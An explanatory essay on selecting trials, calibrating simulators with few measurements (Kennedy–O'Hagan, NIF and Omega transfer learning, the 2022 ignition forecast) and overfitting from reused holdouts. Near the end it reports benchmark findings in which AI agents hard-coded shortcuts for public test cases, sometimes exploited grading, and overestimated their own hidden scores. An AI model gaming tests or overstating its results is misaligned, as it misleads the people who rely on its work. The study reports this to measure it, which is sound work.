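How a team builds its set of models can determine whether their disagreement is useful for choosing trials. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) reports that neural networks trained on the same data from different random starts converged to nearly identical predictions. Training each network on a different resample of the data restored some variety, but selecting by their disagreement was 17 per cent worse than selecting at random on one benchmark and 30 per cent worse on another. With few data, the resamples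 produced very poor fits. Giving each network a different random prior worked best on every benchmark.

Other gains are small or depend on how researchers measure them. *From orbital analysis to active learning* (2025) predicts an energy gap in light-emitting molecules. The best of six selection rules had an average error of 0.069 electronvolts, compared with 0.072 for random selection, but this difference was smaller than the reported variation of either method. Another rule, UCB, did much worse than random selection.

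*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) compares models for designing a car-window seal. Active selection with about 76,000 examples gave a mean squared error 37 per cent lower than random selection with 60,000, but a mean absolute error 25 per cent higher. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so active selection probably reduced the worst errors but made ordinary ones slightly larger. That could suit a team looking for exploits, but not one that wants accurate predictions for typical designs.

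These experiments used far more data than a fusion team would have. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, reports that active selection can perform the same as or worse than random selection when a model starts with little data, when researchers choose large batches, or when conditions change. It also recommends comparing any method with several runs of random selection, because published results for random selection on the same data and settings have differed by as much as 13 per cent.

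A team with five shots cannot make that comparison with real capsules, but it can make it in simulation. It can treat one simulator as reality, use each selection rule to choose five shots from it, and repeat this many times with different starting data. It should also run the test on a simulator that includes physics missing from the models used to select shots, because otherwise the test will make choosing by disagreement look better than it is.

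## Calibrating a simulator with few measurements

If a capsule yields far less than either of two simulators predicts, the team has to pick the better one and then correct it. Calibration usually adjusts numbers in the simulator that nobody knows exactly, such as the opacity of hot iron. But the simulator may also leave out some physics, and the team can then get a good match by giving those numbers wrong values that compensate for what is missing.

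In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a model that allows for both kinds of error. It is one of the most popular approaches to calibration, according to Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018), in *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments*. The model describes each measurement as

*y* = *c* × *f*(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + *e*

where *x* is the set of conditions that the team controls, such as the thickness of a layer, and θ is the set of unknown numbers, which stay the same in every trial. The simulator's output is *f*, *c* is a scale factor, δ(*x*) is the discrepancy that remains after scaling, and *e* is measurement noise. The team starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the results.

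The discrepancy is an unknown curve, so the team has to decide in advance what kind of curve is plausible. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, which treats discrepancies as closely related at similar conditions and almost unrelated at very different ones. Near a trial, the estimated discrepancy follows the measured gap. Far from every trial, it returns to its starting average, usually zero, so the prediction is just the scaled simulator's output with a wide margin of error.

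### A simple machine

In 2014 Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used an imaginary machine to show what can go wrong. When a person puts in effort *x*, the simulator predicts that the machine does θ*x* of work, where θ is its efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the simulator leaves out friction, which reduces the machine's actual work to 0.65*x*/(1 + *x*/20). The scale factor can stay at 1, because changing it would affect the prediction in the same way as changing θ.

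Suppose a team measures the work at 11 evenly spaced levels of effort from 0.2 to 4, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. If the team ignores the discrepancy, it will get a best-fitting efficiency of 0.563, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.560 to 0.565, which is far from the true value of 0.65. With a hundred times as many measurements over the same range, the interval would be a tenth as wide but still centred on the wrong value.

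A careful team would notice that the straight line misses some results by up to 0.08, which is eight times the noise. Adding a discrepancy term could give an excellent fit, but the team could no longer tell what the efficiency is. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy that represents friction reproduces the real machine exactly. So does an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of 0.65*x*/(1 + *x*/20) − 0.5*x*. For any efficiency, some discrepancy gives the same exact fit. Statisticians call this confounding, and more measurements of the same kind do not resolve it.

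Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that a discrepancy term with a vague prior gave correct predictions within the tested range but did not recover the machine's true efficiency. They recovered it only after adding realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. An engineer would know that zero effort produces no work and that friction hardly matters when the effort is small, so the slope of the curve of work against effort near zero must be the efficiency.

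A team that only wants predictions within the tested range may not care about the true efficiency, but an optimiser often leaves that range. If it is maximising work and can use any effort up to 10, it will choose 10. The table compares two models fitted to the 11 results, leaving out noise.

| | Largest error between efforts of 0.2 and 4 | Work at an effort of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, efficiency 0.563 | 0.08 | 5.63 |
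| Efficiency 0.641, minus a loss proportional to the square of the effort | 0.003 | 3.90 |
| Real machine | – | 4.33 |

The straight line's prediction for the optimised design is 30 per cent too high. The second model fits the tested range to well within the noise, so the team would have no reason to doubt it, yet its prediction is 10 per cent too low. The team can therefore infer little from the quality of the fit about the size of the error at the optimised design, or even its direction.

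Fusion physicists face the same problem. They often multiply the simulated X-ray drive by a factor, or add a model of how the capsule material mixes into the fuel, until the simulation matches a shot. Humbird, Peterson and colleagues write in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021) that this improves accuracy in the region immediately around the experiment. A weak drive and heavy mixing can both explain a low yield, but they may lead to different predictions for a thicker capsule. To tell them apart, the team needs other evidence, such as the X-ray ratio from the earlier example or a separate shot that measures the drive.

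### Retraining a network on experiments

Transfer learning is an alternative that does not require the team to write down a discrepancy curve. A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs using adjustable weights. The team trains the network on a task with plenty of data, freezes the weights in most layers, and retrains the rest on a related task with little data. Engineers at NIF had already used this method to sort photographs of damaged optics. They started from a network trained on a large public collection of everyday images and reached over 98 per cent accuracy.

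For calibration, the network first learns to predict the simulator's results, then real ones. The frozen layers keep what it learned from the simulations about how the inputs interact, and the retrained layers adjust the final predictions.

The confounding problem remains, because many settings of the retrained layers can match a few experiments equally well. The network's predictions elsewhere depend on which layers the team froze, how long it retrained the others and what those layers had learned from the simulations. These choices serve the same purpose as Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior, but physical knowledge, such as the fact that friction vanishes at low effort, is harder to express through them than through a prior.

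### Twenty-three shots at Omega

In a 2018 study, Humbird and colleagues applied transfer learning to 23 shots at the Omega laser. The shots differed in nine design parameters. Seven described the laser pulse, and the other two were the capsule's outer radius and ice thickness. The team trained networks on 30,000 simulations that covered the same nine parameters. Each simulation took about ten minutes and was one-dimensional, meaning it treated the capsule as a perfectly symmetrical sphere.

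The simulations produced 19 quantities, but measurements of only five were available for every shot: the neutron yield, the fuel temperature, the time and duration of the burn, and the areal density, which shows how strongly the fuel was compressed. Humbird and colleagues retrained the last two of a network's five layers on 20 randomly chosen shots and tested the network on the other three. They did this for five networks, each with a different random selection of shots. Based on the published layer sizes, each network had several hundred adjustable weights that affected the five quantities, and only 100 measurements to set them.

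For most of the shots, the retraining had to change the predicted yield by more than a factor of ten. On the three test shots left out of each network's retraining, the networks explained on average between 84 and 96 per cent of the variance in each quantity, but three shots per network are very few. As usually defined, this score also ignores any constant error, so a network that overestimated every test result by the same amount would still score 100 per cent.

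Humbird and colleagues also tried retraining the networks on more detailed simulations before retraining them on the experiments. Each shot had one such simulation, which took about ten hours and included effects such as the transfer of energy between crossing laser beams. In a test with a simple formula in place of a laser, the extra step had raised the explained variance from 95 to 98 per cent. At Omega it brought no significant benefit, because the more detailed simulations were no closer to the experiments than the faster ones. A simulator that includes more physics is therefore not necessarily a better starting point.

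In a final test, the team retrained the networks on the 19 oldest shots and predicted the four newest. This is closer to how a team would use the model than the random tests were, and it is harder because the new designs lay slightly outside the range of the old ones. Humbird and colleagues report that the predictions were accurate. But all 23 shots had already been available for the random tests. If the team used results from those tests to choose the learning rate or the number of layers to retrain, the four newest shots had some influence on the model that later predicted them.

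The team then searched for the best design three times, using a network trained on the less accurate simulations, one retrained on the more accurate simulations and one retrained on the experiments. Each search maximised the yield multiplied by the square of the areal density. The first search gave a design with a thick capsule and a very powerful laser pulse. The second gave a thinner capsule and less power, which reduces the energy lost where beams cross. The third gave a thicker capsule, with still less power over a longer time. It also changed the start of the pulse in a way that guards against instabilities, which one-dimensional simulations don't include.

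The experiments had therefore shifted the optimum in a direction that makes physical sense. Humbird and colleagues did not report building the third design. They note that Omega's researchers had reached a similar conclusion about ice thickness using simpler statistical formulas, and had confirmed it with new shots. Because the two analyses used the same database, the new shots are stronger evidence for the thicker ice than the agreement between the analyses. The Omega researchers changed the thickness in small steps and updated their formulas after each shot. Humbird and colleagues advise the same caution with neural networks, which may be inaccurate far from the experimental data.

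### Forty-seven shots at NIF

The method used at Omega does not carry over easily to NIF. NIF's shots differ in so many ways that it is hard to find more than a dozen shots within any ten-parameter range of designs. Also, the most detailed simulations cover only the capsule, so their inputs are not the settings experimenters control.

For the 2021 study, Humbird and colleagues therefore trained a network to correct the simulator's outputs for any design. They began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. This one compressed seven simulated quantities into five numbers, and learned from 160,000 capsule simulations how the quantities vary together. The team then retrained the last two layers to turn the simulated results for a shot into the measured ones. These simulated results came from a one-dimensional model of the gold cylinder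 that needs little computing and had not been adjusted to fit the measurements.

The experimental data came from 47 deuterium–tritium shots over about three years. Humbird and colleagues kept the latest seven for testing and added the other 40 to the training data one at a time, in chronological order, restarting from the original autoencoder each time. The table gives the average errors on the seven test shots after retraining on 20 others. DT stands for reactions between deuterium and tritium, and DD for those between two deuterium nuclei.

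| Quantity | Error of the simulation | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the burn | 9% | 4% |
| Duration of the burn | 50% | 14% |
| Logarithm of DT neutron yield | 73% | 3% |
| Fuel temperature from DT neutrons | 200% | 7% |
| Logarithm of DD neutron yield | 87% | 7% |
| Fuel temperature from DD neutrons | 300% | 7% |
| Share of neutrons slowed by the fuel | 14% | 8% |
| Average of the seven | 105% | 7.1% |

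The study's headline claim that error fell from 110 to less than 7 per cent comes without details of which shots or how much retraining it covers. Errors on the held-back shots average 105 per cent before retraining and 7.1 per cent after, so the claim is roughly right for those shots, but it must come from a slightly different calculation. The two temperatures account for most of the original error. Without them, the simulation's average error would be 47 per cent.

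The 3 per cent error for yield is an error in the logarithm of the yield. For a shot that produces 10¹⁶ neutrons, the base-10 logarithm is 16, and 3 per cent of that is 0.48, which would mean a yield wrong by a factor of three. By the same calculation, the simulation's 73 per cent would mean an error of almost 12 powers of ten. That is not believable, so the team probably rescaled the yields before taking logarithms. If so, the percentages depend on the scale and do not show how far wrong the predicted yields were.

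Humbird and colleagues never trained the network on the seven test shots, and they chose the training settings so that the fit to the training data would settle. But they calculated the test error each time they added a training shot, and saw it level off after about 15 to 20. They then reported the errors after 20 shots, although they had 40. If the curve was nearly flat by then, this choice made little difference. Still, the test shots were not strictly held back, because the team could see their results when deciding what to report.

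A more serious concern is that the study compares the network with an unadjusted simulation, which is easy to beat when it gets the temperature wrong by a factor of three or four. Humbird and colleagues note that many NIF campaigns achieve similar results, which is why a correction based on outputs can work. But if shots are similar, a team could also predict the next one without a simulator, by averaging the previous ones. The network had 140 measurements from 20 shots to fit the 187 adjustable weights in its retrained layers, so it may have learned little more than that average. Comparing the network with this average would show how much the simulations contributed.

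### The ignition forecast

All of these shots took place before NIF's near-ignition of August 2021, which yielded 1.35 MJ and proved hard to repeat. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, list the obstacles to predicting such shots: there are few of them, the instruments do not record everything that matters, and each shot differs from the last in unknown ways. The team used the repeats to measure this variation and then applied it to a new design. Kustowski and colleagues describe the steps:

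1. For each shot, the team works out which flaws would make a simulated capsule reproduce the measurements. Eight inputs describe the flaws, which include uneven heating, mistimed shocks and the mixing of capsule material into the fuel. This takes about a million predictions, so an emulator stands in for the simulator.
2. The team combines the flaws from all the shots into one probability distribution.
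3. It runs a few dozen simulations of the new design and retrains the emulator on them. Training a new emulator would take far more simulations, and the team may have only two weeks before the shot.
4. It passes the distribution of flaws through the retrained emulator. The probability of ignition is the share of outcomes in which the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy.

Here the team used transfer learning to go from one set of simulations to another, and used the experiments to infer the flaws. The method assumes that the new design will have the same flaws as the old one. It also has the confounding problem, because the first step attributes every mismatch to a flaw in the capsule or its heating. If the real cause is physics missing from the simulator, the inferred flaws only stand in for that physics and may not reproduce its effects in a thicker capsule.

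The new design had a thicker capsule, and the laser energy rose from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ. According to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, the designers used traditional methods for the design and machine learning only for the forecast. The first shot at the higher energy, in September 2022, yielded more than 1 MJ. The designers then made the implosion more symmetric, and on 5 December 2022 the next version yielded 3.15 MJ, NIF's first ignition.

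### Which probability came first

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, published in June 2023, gives the fullest timeline. The team finished its analysis in late November 2022, estimated the chance of ignition at "just a shade over 50%", and showed graphs of the forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot.

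Other early accounts agree. FedScoop reports that the laboratory's director told a press conference eight days after the shot that the forecast had been "better than 50%". In insideHPC's *Due Credit* (2022), the physicist Brian Spears said that it was the first forecast in which ignition was the most likely outcome. The abstract of a later talk at Imperial College London puts the forecast made a week before the shot at around 50 per cent.

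The reported probabilities of ignition vary. A graph in the June 2023 article gives 50.2 per cent for the December shot and 17.3 per cent for the August 2021 design, while November 2023 slides by Kustowski and colleagues give 48 and 7 per cent. The December figures are practically the same, although only the first is above 50 per cent. The August 2021 figures differ by more than a factor of two, so the team probably changed its model or calculation in between. Neither August 2021 figure was a forecast, because the team built the model from that shot and its repeats.

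The highest figure appeared in August 2025, when *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reported in its abstract that the team had predicted ignition before the experiment with a probability greater than 70 per cent. Gizmodo gives the figure as 74 per cent, but also reports that later changes to the model's physics had raised its result from 50 to 70 per cent. Gizmodo calls this an increase in accuracy, though the numbers match the two probabilities.

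The evidence therefore points to a forecast of about 50 per cent, fixed in late November 2022, and a later figure of 74 per cent from a model that the team revised after it knew the result. The 2025 abstract contradicts this, but every account from the first year after the shot gives a figure near 50. The revised model may well be better, but it should not get credit for predicting a shot whose result the team already knew.

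### What one success shows

One success is weak evidence about which probability was right. Ignition is 1.5 times as probable at a 74 per cent chance as at 50 per cent, so even odds between the two figures would shift only to about 60:40 in favour of 74 per cent. A forecast of 100 per cent would have done even better by this measure. The team would need about 28 shots of the same design, or nearly three years of NIF's full-scale fuel shots, to tell 50 from 74 per cent using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power.

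A failure would not have refuted the forecast either, since a 50 per cent chance makes both outcomes equally likely. The success is better evidence that the new design was an improvement, because the forecast 50 per cent chance of ignition was about three times one estimate for the old design (17.3 per cent) and about seven times the other (7 per cent). However, the designers already had other reasons to expect an improvement, so the success is weaker evidence of what the statistical model added.

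The forecast also covered the yield, which is a stricter test than a yes-or-no prediction. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4.1 MJ, and the shot gave 3.15 MJ. This projection cannot be the forecast's median, which must have been about 2.05 MJ if the chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ was about 50 per cent. Spears recalled that the result fell towards the upper end of the forecast's middle 50 per cent range. That is a good result, but half of all shots would land in that range if the forecast was right, and a vague forecast has a wide range that is easy to hit.

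Kelli Humbird, who worked on the forecast, likewise said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The team planned to forecast the next several shots too. Kustowski and colleagues later reported that further shots with the 2.05 MJ laser had validated the predictions. If the forecasts' stated uncertainty is right, about half of the results should fall inside the middle 50 per cent range. If nearly all of them do, the forecasts were too vague, and if very few do, they were overconfident.

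More confident forecasts are easier to test. Kustowski and colleagues used the same method on three designs that NIF had not yet tried, and estimated their chances of ignition at 74, 83 and 93 per cent. If the third design failed twice in two shots, that would be strong evidence against the forecast, because at 93 per cent this should happen only once in about 200 pairs of shots. The predicted yields still vary widely, and for the second design the middle half runs from 2.8 to 7.3 MJ. NIF's two 2025 shots of the same target design differed on a similar scale.

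### How many measurements a new setting needs

In the NIF study, the error on the test shots stopped falling after 15 to 20 shots. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics*, studies how the number of measurements needed depends on what has changed since the original data were collected. Microfluidic devices push liquids through very narrow channels, for instance to make droplets of a chosen size. Learned simulators predict droplet size from the channel shape, flow rates and chemicals. A laboratory that buys a new device or switches to a new soap-like additive needs to know how many measurements to take before it can rely on the simulator again.

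Zhang first rebuilt a published simulator and tested it in the usual way, by hiding a random fifth of its 868 measurements. The average error in droplet diameter was 5.3 per cent on the hidden measurements and 11.0 per cent on 64 measurements from other publications. The simulator's margins of error were even less reliable than its predictions. Ranges meant to contain 90 per cent of results contained 91 per cent of the hidden measurements but only 55 per cent of those from other publications. The random split was therefore a poor guide to how the simulator would perform in a new setting and how far to trust its stated uncertainty.

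The main experiment replayed six public tables of measurements on droplets and liposomes (tiny fatty capsules). Zhang held out one group at a time, such as all results from one device, laboratory or additive, which gave 107 test cases. In each case, a simulator trained on the other groups received a few measurements from the held-out group and learned to correct its remaining errors. Zhang counted the simulator as usable once its error on the rest of that group was no more than 1.25 times its error in development.

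| What had changed | Cases usable within 20 measurements |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 94% |
| Laboratory | 90% |
| Device | 40% |

A new device was by far the hardest change. It alters the physical process itself, and the original data may not show how. Similarly, in an earlier droplet study that Zhang cites, the model explained 80 to 83 per cent of the variance for new viscosities in the same device, but only 48 per cent when the channel depth changed. The model did equally poorly with a fluid that thins strongly as it flows, so a change of chemistry can also be hard.

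The chemistry figure also depends on how strictly one reads the study's rule about measurement noise. A strict reading lowers it from 94 to 27 per cent. The definition of "usable" is fairly generous in two further ways. It is relative, so a simulator that was poor in development has an easy target. It also uses the median over many random choices of which measurements to take, so a team that makes only one choice could do worse about half the time.

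Zhang found that planning a budget from the type of change, using results from other tables, worked about as well as could be expected on a new table. A team could therefore set aside more trials for a new device than for a new chemical before measuring anything. But no statistic calculated without new measurements could show that an individual design's prediction was safe. None of the tested stopping rules did better than continuing to measure, once Zhang accounted for what a full recalibration would require.

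The simulator's accuracy across all designs mattered less when the aim was to hit a target droplet size. The best method proposed a design immediately and updated the simulator after every measurement. It came within 10 per cent of the target after an average of 2.8 measurements, compared with 3.3 for the reference method. On harder targets with a tolerance of 3 per cent, it needed 5.7 measurements, while random proposals needed 11.4. A team that wants one good design may therefore need far fewer trials than a team that wants a simulator it can trust for every design.

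The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher and includes no new laboratory work. Because it replays old tables, it can search only designs that somebody had already chosen to make, which probably excludes the strange ones an optimiser might propose. But Zhang fixed many of the hypotheses and rules before seeing the results and reports the negative findings in full, which makes selective reporting less likely. The numbers apply to droplets and liposomes and may not carry over to fusion, where 20 full-scale fuel shots would take about two years. If the pattern does carry over, calibrating a simulator on Omega and applying it to NIF is the hardest kind of change, because NIF is a different device.

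## Overfitting to the few trials available

A laboratory that waits two years for 20 fuel shots will want to use them more than once. It may compare designs on them, tune its simulator to them, and then cite them as evidence that the design and the simulator are good. Comparing and tuning on the same shots makes the results look better than new trials would, which statisticians call overfitting.

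A team can overfit to its few trials in three ways. It can test many designs and keep the one with the best results, which partly reflect luck. It can retune its simulator until the simulator matches the trials meant to check it. Or it can end up with a design that suits some quirk of the test equipment or procedure, so that the design passes in one laboratory and fails elsewhere. New trials with the same setup will usually reveal the first two problems, but a design that suits the setup will pass those trials as well.

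### The best of 50 designs

Suppose a team tests 50 designs ten times each, and every design has a true success rate of 50 per cent. Any one design has a 5.5 per cent chance of eight or more successes, so the chance that at least one of the 50 looks at least 80 per cent reliable is 1 − 0.945⁵⁰, or about 94 per cent. The design with the best record would average 8.4 successes in these trials but only five in ten new ones.

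This is the optimiser's curse again, caused by luck in the trials instead of simulator error. If the team lists all 50 designs in advance, it can allow for the number of comparisons by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of a false result equally among them. Each design then gets 0.1 per cent, and only ten successes in ten trials are rare enough to count as evidence that a design succeeds more than half the time.

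Teams often drop weak designs early and spend the remaining trials on the leaders, which also distorts the comparison between designs. Suppose two designs both succeed half the time, and a team gives each five trials, then ten more to whichever is ahead. On average, the leader finishes with a measured success rate of 54 per cent and the other with 38 per cent. The extra trials dilute the leader's early good luck, but the other design gets no more trials to offset its bad luck.

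Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, explain that ordinary tests and confidence intervals may not have their stated error rates in adaptive experiments. They instead simulate the whole experiment many times under an assumed success rate, including the rule for allocating trials, and reject that rate if the real average would be unusual under it. They prove that this works as the number of trials grows without limit, but that proof doesn't guarantee the error rates for a team with only 20 trials. Such a team would do better to run new trials of the winning design and estimate its success rate from those alone.

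### What each answer costs

Overfitting is easier to handle when a list of 50 designs is fixed in advance. It is harder under adaptive reuse, where the team uses earlier results from a test to make new choices and then judges those choices by the same test. The team can score any number of simulator versions against a stored trial result without new physical runs. A new design does need new runs, but if the team always runs them under the same 20 conditions, its designs can come to fit those conditions.

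If the team chooses a single design in advance and tests it in *n* randomly drawn trials, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the observed success rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). Setting this bound equal to δ, the permitted chance of a misleading result, gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)). With 20 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.30.

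Now suppose that an AI designer receives *k* yes-or-no answers from these trials, such as whether each design beat the last one, before it settles on a final design. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each leads to a particular final design. In principle, someone could list all 2ᵏ designs before the first trial. The chance that at least one design on the list has a misleading result is at most the sum of the chances for each of them:

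2ᵏ × 2exp(−2ε²*n*) = δ

Solving for ε gives the new margin:

ε = √((ln(2/δ) + *k* ln 2)/(2*n*))

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves more generally that if the answers can take any of *m* forms, reusing the data multiplies the chance of a bad outcome by at most *m*. This bound also holds when the designer makes random choices, because the argument applies to every possible result of those choices.

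| Yes-or-no answers received | Margin, 20 trials | Margin, 200 trials | Margin, 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.030 |

After the team has received ten answers from the same 20 trials, an observed success rate of 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate as low as about 38 per cent. The team would need 58 trials to bring the margin of error back to 0.30. If the final design passes all 20 trials, a more exact calculation puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 39 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a design chosen without seeing any answers.

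More detailed answers widen the margin of error faster. The number of successes in 20 trials has 21 possible values, so it can carry as much information as four or five yes-or-no answers. Reporting ten such scores from the same trials raises the margin of error on the success rate to 0.92, which rules out almost nothing.

Most designers will do much less damage than these worst-case limits allow, but even a crude procedure can do a fair amount. Suppose the team has recorded whether each of 20 shots ignited, and rates a simulator by how many of these outcomes it reproduces. Someone submits ten fake simulators whose predictions are coin tosses, and learns only whether each got at least half right. They reverse all the predictions of any simulator that got fewer than half right, then take a majority vote for each shot.

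The combined simulator reproduces 71 per cent of the 20 stored outcomes on average, but it would do no better than chance on new shots. With 10,000 stored outcomes, the same ten answers would raise its score only to 51 per cent. The procedure is a variant of an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015) devised in *The Ladder* against the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions.

An engineer who adjusts a simulator's opacity, then the drive, then the mixing, and keeps whatever improves the match to old shots, is gathering the same kind of information as someone who picks the changes by tossing coins and keeps those that improve the match. An automated search could try thousands of settings in an afternoon. Because experiments are scarce, a fusion team can test only a limited number of designs, but it can still retune a simulator to old shots as often as it likes.

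### The reusable holdout

Machine-learning researchers have looked for ways to answer many questions from one set of held-back data, which they call a holdout. The method that Dwork and colleagues propose, Thresholdout, divides the data into an open set, which the designer can study freely, and a sealed set, which only a program can read. The program works as follows:

1. The designer submits something to score, and the program calculates its average score on each set.
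2. The program compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the score on the open set, which the designer could already calculate.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the score on the sealed set with more noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

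Most answers therefore reveal only that the two sets roughly agree. The noise provides differential privacy, meaning that changing any single trial would hardly change the probability of any answer. The designer can't learn the peculiarities of individual trials, so it can't fit them.

Dwork and colleagues compared an ordinary holdout with Thresholdout on artificial data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 cases and 10,000 variables, none related to the outcome. An analyst kept variables that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63 per cent, although no classifier could truly beat 50 per cent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. In a second experiment, 20 variables did carry information, and an analyst using Thresholdout could still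 find a good classifier.

The guarantee doesn't help with only tens of trials. For ten questions, a margin of 0.5, 95 per cent confidence and the smallest possible budget, the proof needs about 41,000 trials. That figure is conservative, and the published experiment used less noise than the proof requires. But with 20 trials, changing one outcome changes the average success rate by 0.05, so noise large enough to hide a single outcome would also hide most of the differences a team wants to measure.

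*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a later confidence bound for Thresholdout. The bound's margin is always at least the threshold divided by √δ. With a threshold of 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the margin is at least 0.18, however many trials the team has.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, aims to give an accurate score only for the best entry so far, which is all a competition needs. It keeps a record of the best score and compares each new entry's score with it. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so the entrant learns only that there was no clear improvement.

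A version of the Ladder without a fixed step compares the new design with the record holder condition by condition. It publishes a new score only if the average improvement exceeds the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*. Suppose a new design succeeds in four of 20 conditions where the record holder failed, and fails in one where the record holder succeeded. The improvement is 0.15 and the required step is 0.11, so the Ladder publishes a new record. If the new design gained two conditions and lost one, the improvement would be 0.05 and the required step 0.09, so the published record would not change.

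In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, scores from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, soon became badly misleading, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the error expected by chance. Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle competition with the Ladder. The ranking changed very little, so honest entrants would have lost almost nothing.

With 20 trials and ten entries, however, the Ladder's error bound guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a probability above 1 for every choice of step and margin. A margin of 0.2 would take several thousand trials. Even more are needed if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts. AI agents that share their results but keep separate records would cause the same problem.

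A team with few trials can still reveal as little as possible and count the possible sequences of answers directly. If it reports only whether each design passed, and ends the test at the first failure, ten answers can form only 11 sequences. The first failure can come at any of the ten places or not at all. With 20 trials, the margin grows from 0.30 to 0.39, compared with 0.52 for ten unrestricted answers. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method generalises this by allowing a fixed number of failures.

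### Why large test sets held up

In practice, reuse has done less harm than these bounds allow. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against a public ranking, while a separate set of data, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

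Some of the reasons could also apply to small tests. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a holdout only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. In the competition they studied, the best entries also tended to fail on the same cases, so luck had less effect on the differences between their scores. Engineers who make modest changes to one design may likewise get results that rise and fall together.

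But the size of the test sets probably explains much of why the competitions showed little overfitting. In the coin-tossing example, ten answers inflated the score by 21 percentage points with 20 outcomes and by one point with 10,000. Results from large test sets therefore cannot rule out serious overfitting to 20 shots. Kaggle entrants also knew that other data would decide the winner, which gave them a reason to avoid overfitting that a team with no second test lacks.

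### Hidden cases in engineering tasks

Competition data also differ from engineering trials in that the public and final sets usually come from the same source, which is often untrue in engineering tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents up to 18 hours on each of 26 engineering tasks, from speeding up software to designing an aircraft. The agents could test their work on some provided cases but were scored on hidden ones. Fourteen models made eight attempts at every task.

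Across the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, the finished work scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. The scale runs from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimated ceiling. When asked to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, Google's Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded shortcuts for functions in the public examples, and these shortcuts failed the hidden checks. Across the software tasks, 134 of 896 attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

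This happened mostly because the agents had not tested their work on anything unlike the provided cases. Little of it was deliberate cheating, since an audit found attempts to exploit the grading in only 38 of 2,912 runs. When the models later read the logs of their own runs and forecast their hidden scores, they overestimated them by 21 points on average.

The gap depended heavily on how the hidden cases differed. In nine tasks, both sets came from the same source, and for five of these the gap was at most 3.1 points, which Cole and colleagues describe as similar to Kaggle's. But a common source did not guarantee a small gap, since another of the nine tasks, compressing a database's history of changes, had a gap of 54 points. Where the hidden cases differed by design, the average gap was 24 points. Some of that gap exists because the hidden cases were harder or unfamiliar, and would remain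 even without overfitting.

The aircraft task comes closest to a small trial budget. Agents had twelve test flights in a private simulator, which then graded their design on 34 hidden flights with different winds and small variations in how the aircraft was built. Scores on the provided flight conditions were 13 points too high, but they were still a good guide to which design to choose. A randomly chosen attempt scored 29 on the hidden flights, the attempt with the best provided score averaged 50, and a perfect choice would have averaged 54. Most of the advantage remained when Cole and colleagues flew the designs another 170 times each. A reused test can therefore help with choosing a design even when it overstates how well that design will perform.

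Cole and colleagues gave two models another hour to improve finished work on two tasks. In half the runs, they told the models to validate every change against the provided cases, but this made no measurable difference to the hidden scores. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases stayed level or rose, so a team watching only those cases would have missed the decline.

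All the tasks ran on computers, and the benchmark's designers kept only those that AI agents found hard, so the 18-point gap is not an estimate for engineering in general, and certainly not for fusion.

### When the design fits the test equipment

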